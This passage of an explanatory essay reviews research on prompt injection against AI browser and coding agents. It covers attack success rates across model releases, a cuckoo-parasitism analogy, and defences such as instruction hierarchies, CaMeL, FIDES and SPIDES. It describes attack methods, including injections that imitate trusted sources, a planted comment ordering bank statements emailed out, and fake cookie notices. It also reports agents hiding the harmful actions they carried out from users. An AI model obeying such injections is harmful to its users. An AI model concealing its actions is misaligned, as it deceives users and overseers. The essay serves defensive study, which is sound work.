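Attack success rates fell overall, but not at every release. Mythos 5 did far worse than Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tested the last four models with auto mode, which checks the pages an agent reads and the actions it is about to take. In those tests, one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against the other three.

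In September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reported a revised test with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 6.04% of attempts against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 again did best, at 0.28%. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, but up to about 2.7% of similar environments could still be vulnerable (95% confidence). Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

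### What a stronger attacker can do

Anthropic's red-teamers developed the attacks used in the September test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the company then ran them on newer models. A low success rate may mean only that attacks designed for an old model work less well on its successors.

Results from coding agents suggest that a better attacker could succeed much more often. Gray Swan, a security company, built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. After Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate on the same scenarios was 90.93%. Against Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Real attackers would probably do worse, because both versions had practised on the test scenarios.

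Continual change fits these results better than the other two courses. Newer models resist the attacks their developers already know, as the lag view predicts, but stronger attacks then raise the success rate again. The record covers little more than a year, so a stable level could still emerge.

The tests cannot show whether attacks are no longer worthwhile for real attackers, because developers and their partners arrange the attacks in the tests. Google found an increase in malicious injections on the public web, which is weak evidence that attackers haven't given up.

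### OpenAI's reports and public competitions

OpenAI expects the contest to continue. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before anyone exploits them. According to ITPro, OpenAI also continuously trains new versions of the agent against attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed.

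OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.5 cover a fixed set of known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. They do not cover browsing. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Public competitions allow comparisons between developers. Dziemian and colleagues describe one that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models while the models were coding, using tools such as email, or operating a computer through its screen. About 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust.

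For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If attackers had been running out of ideas, successes would have become rarer. But the competition lasted only three weeks and the developers did not update the models in response, so it is weak evidence about how a longer contest would go.

Gray Swan later turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It hardly changed for OpenAI's models, going from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later edition of the test with newer attacks, the chance was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

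### A small chance, many times over

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Measured success rises more slowly than this formula implies. The table uses Anthropic's published results, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and by VentureBeat. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt success rate.

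| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99% |

An agent may resist nearly every attack in one situation and be easy to fool in another, so attempts are not independent. In the browser test with 129 environments, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 environments. In those 11, attacks worked about four times in ten. Repeating a failed attack may therefore achieve little, but an attacker who finds a weak spot can exploit it repeatedly.

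A female cuckoo lays only about eight eggs in a season. If each had a 1% chance of success, she would have about an 8% chance of producing even one chick that year.

Thousands of copies of the same agent can read a single web page. If 10,000 copies read it and each has a 1% chance of following its injection, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. Because the copies share one model, they may tend to fail together, so a given injection might work on most of them or almost none.

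Whether attacks pay depends on how many agents they reach as well as how often they succeed. Suppose an attacker spends *K* to find an attack that works and *k* to deliver it each time. Each delivery succeeds with probability *s*, and a success is worth *v*. If the attack reaches *N* agents before it stops working, it pays when:

*N*(*sv* − *k*) > *K*

With made-up values of $1,000 for *K*, a tenth of a cent for *k*, 1% for *s* and $10 for *v*, the attacker breaks even after about 10,100 deliveries. If developers reduce the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 111,000 deliveries to break even. Developers can also make the attack unprofitable by blocking it before it reaches that many agents.

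### Where the comparison with cuckoos bends

The ability to plan favours attackers. A cuckoo finch cannot try out an egg before she lays it, but an attacker can test many injections privately and publish only one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Only 0.5% of the original attempts against Opus 4.5 had succeeded, so testing first could make an attacker far more effective. Developers can also test attacks in advance, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker, but an attacker can still succeed by finding one serious weakness they missed.

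Developers benefit from fast updates, because changing every copy of an agent at once reduces *N* in the formula. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that informs the training of later models and safeguards. But an update makes every copy easier to fool if the new model is less robust than the old one, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's browser test.

When web agents share one model, attackers have the advantage until the developer responds. An African cuckoo's egg that fools one drongo would usually fail with another, because eggs differ between females. Copies of an agent are more like a population in which every female lays eggs that look the same, so an attack that fools one copy is likely to fool others.

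Different models can also share weaknesses. In the competition, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes. The 44 attacks in Gray Swan's collection that had fooled Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. When a developer finds a weakness, one fix can protect every copy of its agent, but other companies' agents may remain vulnerable.

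Attackers benefit when an agent's failures go unnoticed. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its brood whether or not it detects the deception, so selection favours warblers that reject cuckoo eggs. But if an agent deceives its user about what it has done, the user may never complain, and then the developer has no reason to change the agent.

Such failures may be common. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final message. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its message concealed it 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic collects some of the attacks in its library by monitoring real use, but monitoring cannot add attacks that nobody detects. Defences may therefore improve most against attacks that are easy to notice.

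### Do attackers move to easier targets?

The lag view predicts that attackers will respond to a good defence by turning to weaker agents or other stages of a task. They would gain from choosing weaker agents. In the September browser test, Anthropic's safety systems automatically passed some of Fable 5.1's work to older models. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts passed to Opus 4.8 and less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. However, attackers did not choose the older model, and the attempts that reached it may have differed in other ways.

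The competition provides only weak evidence of switching. Participants could move freely between models, and they made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5. But most models attracted a similar number of people, and the organisers hid the models' names, so participants could only learn which were weak by trying them.

Attackers may have less to gain from switching if cheap models become more robust. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

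There is even less evidence that attackers change the kind or stage of task they target. In the later edition of Gray Swan's test, the chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. Attackers would therefore do best to target agents that work through a screen, but these rates do not show whether they do. The original competition could not show whether attackers spread an attack over several stages, because it gave the agent only one turn to respond. Developers could look for such changes by recording which agent and which stage of the task each detected attack targeted, including attacks that failed.

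## Can checking where text comes from replace judging how it looks?

Reed warblers reject an egg that appears before they have begun to lay, however closely it matches their own, because none of their own eggs could be in the nest yet. Once they start laying, they have to judge eggs by appearance. A web agent's harness receives the user's request and the page separately, so it can always record which is which. Agents designed to use that record can avoid following instructions on a page, but they still have to judge whether the page's contents are true.

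### Why a model judges by appearance

A language model receives the user's request, the page and its own earlier output as one stream of text. The harness labels each part, but the labels are also text in the stream, and the model may give them little weight.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels that mark where text comes from matter to a model. They put identical passages under different labels, trained simple classifiers to read the label from the model's internal activity, and then tested the classifiers on a conversation. For text that sounded like the model's own reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the labels attributed everything to the user.

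Attackers usually can't change the labels that mark where text comes from, but they can imitate the style of text from another source. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks that confused the model least about their source succeeded 2% of the time, while those that confused it most succeeded 70% of the time. A label in the model's input is therefore a poor counterpart to the cisticola's categories, because the model's decision doesn't depend on the label alone.

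### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. For example, the user's request outranks text on a web page. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the first such training, in 2024, used invented conflicts to teach GPT-3.5 three levels of priority.

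Training does reduce errors. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. But attacks that imitated a trusted source succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. In a related test, rewording such attacks to remove the imitation but keep the argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also reports that the instruction hierarchy has proved brittle in recent evaluations.

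In signal detection terms, training can move the two curves apart, but they still overlap. Some methods may only move the threshold. The five-level successor to the GPT-3.5 paper tested a technique that adds an origin marker to each piece of text inside the model, and found that it mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice on a printing company's web page. The page gives an amount and an account number. Below them, a stranger has left a comment telling AI agents to email the user's bank statements to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads all of this before it decides what to do.

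CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the decision first. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its two parts: a pair of models with different powers, and a record of where each value came from. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the page, finds the amount and account number, and pays.
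2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the page and supplies the two values.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records that both values came from the page.
4. Before paying, the software checks a rule about which sources may supply an account number. If the page is not one of them, it stops the payment.

The comment cannot make the agent send the bank statements, because the program has no step for sending email. But the comment could still make the second model return the wrong account number, so the agent also needs the rule in the last step.

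That rule can also block genuine invoices. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a system that allowed payments only to approved accounts. The system blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of harmless banking tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and replaces untrusted text with a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the text. It can also ask an isolated model a narrow question, such as whether the invoice is overdue, because a yes or no cannot carry an instruction. If the planner reads the page itself, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks the payment.

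### Security and lost tasks on one benchmark

AgentDojo is a set of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested several designs on it using GPT-4o. The completion rates below average the results for the four kinds of task.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
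| Ordinary agent with security rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with security rules | 0 | 50% |

FIDES only partly supports the earlier prediction that marks of origin would reduce both kinds of error. It stopped every attack and lost fewer tasks than the other agent that did so, but it lost far more than the agent with no defence.

CaMeL similarly stopped nearly all attacks in tests but left most tasks unfinished. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found almost no successful attacks, and the agent completed about 40% of tasks.

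Agents complete more harmless tasks when the rules are more precise. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of harmless AgentDojo tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5% under rules written for individual actions and the values they use. With no such rules and only a repeated reminder of the user's request, it completed 83.7%.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because in practice a user would have to approve its important actions and the benchmark doesn't count those approvals. Their successor to FIDES, called Prudentia, gives the planner the rules and lets it ask the user to approve a piece of data as trustworthy. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.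 With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

The user would confirm that the invoice is genuine before the agent paid it. This moves the judgement to a person, who may also judge the invoice by how it looks. In the Claude Code test, people let most of the dangerous commands through, so many might approve an invoice without checking it.

### Tracking origin on a web page

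AgentDojo's tools return data in separate fields, such as an email's sender and subject, but a shop's web page mixes the shop's own buttons with customers' reviews. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) have site owners mark the parts they cannot vouch for, and software hides those parts from the agent.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea, but also tracks private data and uses a list of sites that the user trusts. It keeps its labels outside the text that the model reads, so imitating a style does not change them. If untrusted text could have influenced an action on a trusted site, SPIDES prompts the user first.

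The researchers tested it on 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks across 28 simulated websites. The figures below combine their results for different types of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Successful attacks, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 92.5% |
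| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES. The rates for the ordinary agent are high because, in most attacks, the researchers assumed that any model that read the hostile text would obey it. These rates measure how often hostile text reached the model, not how often the model would have obeyed it. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that material.

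SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. It was tested on the assumption that users always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, so some attacks would probably get through with real users.

Baya avoids asking by planning the whole task in advance, as CaMeL does. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Baya a documented list of the operations each website offers. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, while an ordinary agent that could use both website interfaces and a browser completed 66.7%. In a separate security test, 16.2% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none succeeded against Baya.

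Here, tracking origin improved security without reducing overall task completion, probably because the list made each site easier to use. But Baya took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent, and the researchers had to prepare each site's list by hand.

Labels can also be wrong. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model label real sites from their structure alone, it missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab, though none on Reddit. About a fifth of what it hid on GitLab was trusted. Missing an untrusted element can lead to a false acceptance and hiding a trusted one can lead to a false rejection, so both errors can still occur, but they now start with whoever writes the labels instead of the agent.

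### Signatures and verified sites

All these designs depend on identifying whose site the agent is on. A browser checks this with a certificate, which shows that the browser has reached the address it requested and not an impostor. A digital signature can do the same for a single document. The printer signs the invoice with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

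A secret key is much harder to guess than an egg's appearance is to match. A parasite that lays at random in zitting cisticola nests matches the host's egg category about one time in six. If it lays in six nests, it has a 67% chance of at least one match (1 − (5/6)⁶). A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have about one chance in 11 billion of finding it. Attackers therefore try to steal keys or trick their owners instead.

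A valid signature shows that someone with the printer's key signed the invoice, but not that the amount is right or that the printer did the work. Likewise, a fake shop can get a valid certificate for its own address, and an honest shop's certificate doesn't show who wrote the reviews on its pages.

Nikolić and colleagues accept that their method needs an honest site owner. They point out that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so a list of trusted sites could cover much of what people do online. On other, more obscure sites, the agent would fall back on ordinary filters, which judge text by its appearance. Injections were more common on obscure sites in the Common Crawl search.

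### False content in a sound plan

Chow and colleagues class a task as safe if a fixed program can complete it. One of their examples is adding the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. If a seller has faked the ratings, the program still runs as written and picks the seller's product. Agents already give ratings a lot of weight, and tracking where text comes from doesn't change that. It also doesn't help when an honest page is out of date. Chow and colleagues exclude false information from what Baya is meant to prevent.

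Layout can also mislead an agent that follows a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. Their plans include steps for common obstacles, such as closing a cookie notice. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice led the agent to the attacker's site by triggering a step that the planner had written. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped only some of these advertisements.

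*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that injected instructions almost never worked, even without added defences, but false data got past most defences, though not CaMeL's strictest version.

The designers have partial answers. Nikolić and colleagues have the isolated model read each review separately, so an instruction in one review cannot change how it reads the others. An attacker would have to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result. This helps on a site with many honest customers, but not where the seller writes all the reviews. If the agent must find one item among many, they suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. SPIDES lets the agent read untrusted data but then requires approval for important actions. It stopped all six of the benchmark's false-data attacks, though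 the test again assumed a perfect user.

### When the next step depends on the page

Some requests, such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", leave the plan to someone else. No agent can both follow such an email freely and ignore every instruction in it. Chow and colleagues exclude these tasks from Baya's scope.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found that every task in WebArena, the set of simulated websites, could in principle follow a plan made in advance, and that 81% needed no language model once the program was running. In AgentDojo, by contrast, 44% of banking tasks and 5% of office tasks have right actions that depend on data the agent finds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of another benchmark's GitHub, shopping and daily-life tasks, because its planner could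 not plan them fully in advance.

Better planners help with tasks that are merely hard to foresee. Foerster and colleagues had their planner prepare for many possible screens, with about 40 branches per plan compared with 4 in AgentDojo. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading agents achieve without the defence, and stronger planning models did better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that a planner must know the format of a tool's results in advance, but describes documenting it as a modest, one-time job.

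### Redesigning the decision

Biology offers no close parallel to this change. A host that rejects eggs by appearance cannot switch to a new method all at once, because selection can only build on existing variation, and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce well enough to persist. But an engineer can take the decision away from the part of the system that reads the page, even if every half-finished version is useless.

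The web is harder to redesign than one agent. Site owners gain little from labelling reviews until agents read the labels, and developers have little reason to build agents that do so while few sites provide them. Adoption may therefore need intermediate steps that are each useful on their own. Nikolić and colleagues note that OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility tags so that its browser agent can use their pages more reliably. Owners who add these tags for reliability could also label where text comes from in the same code.
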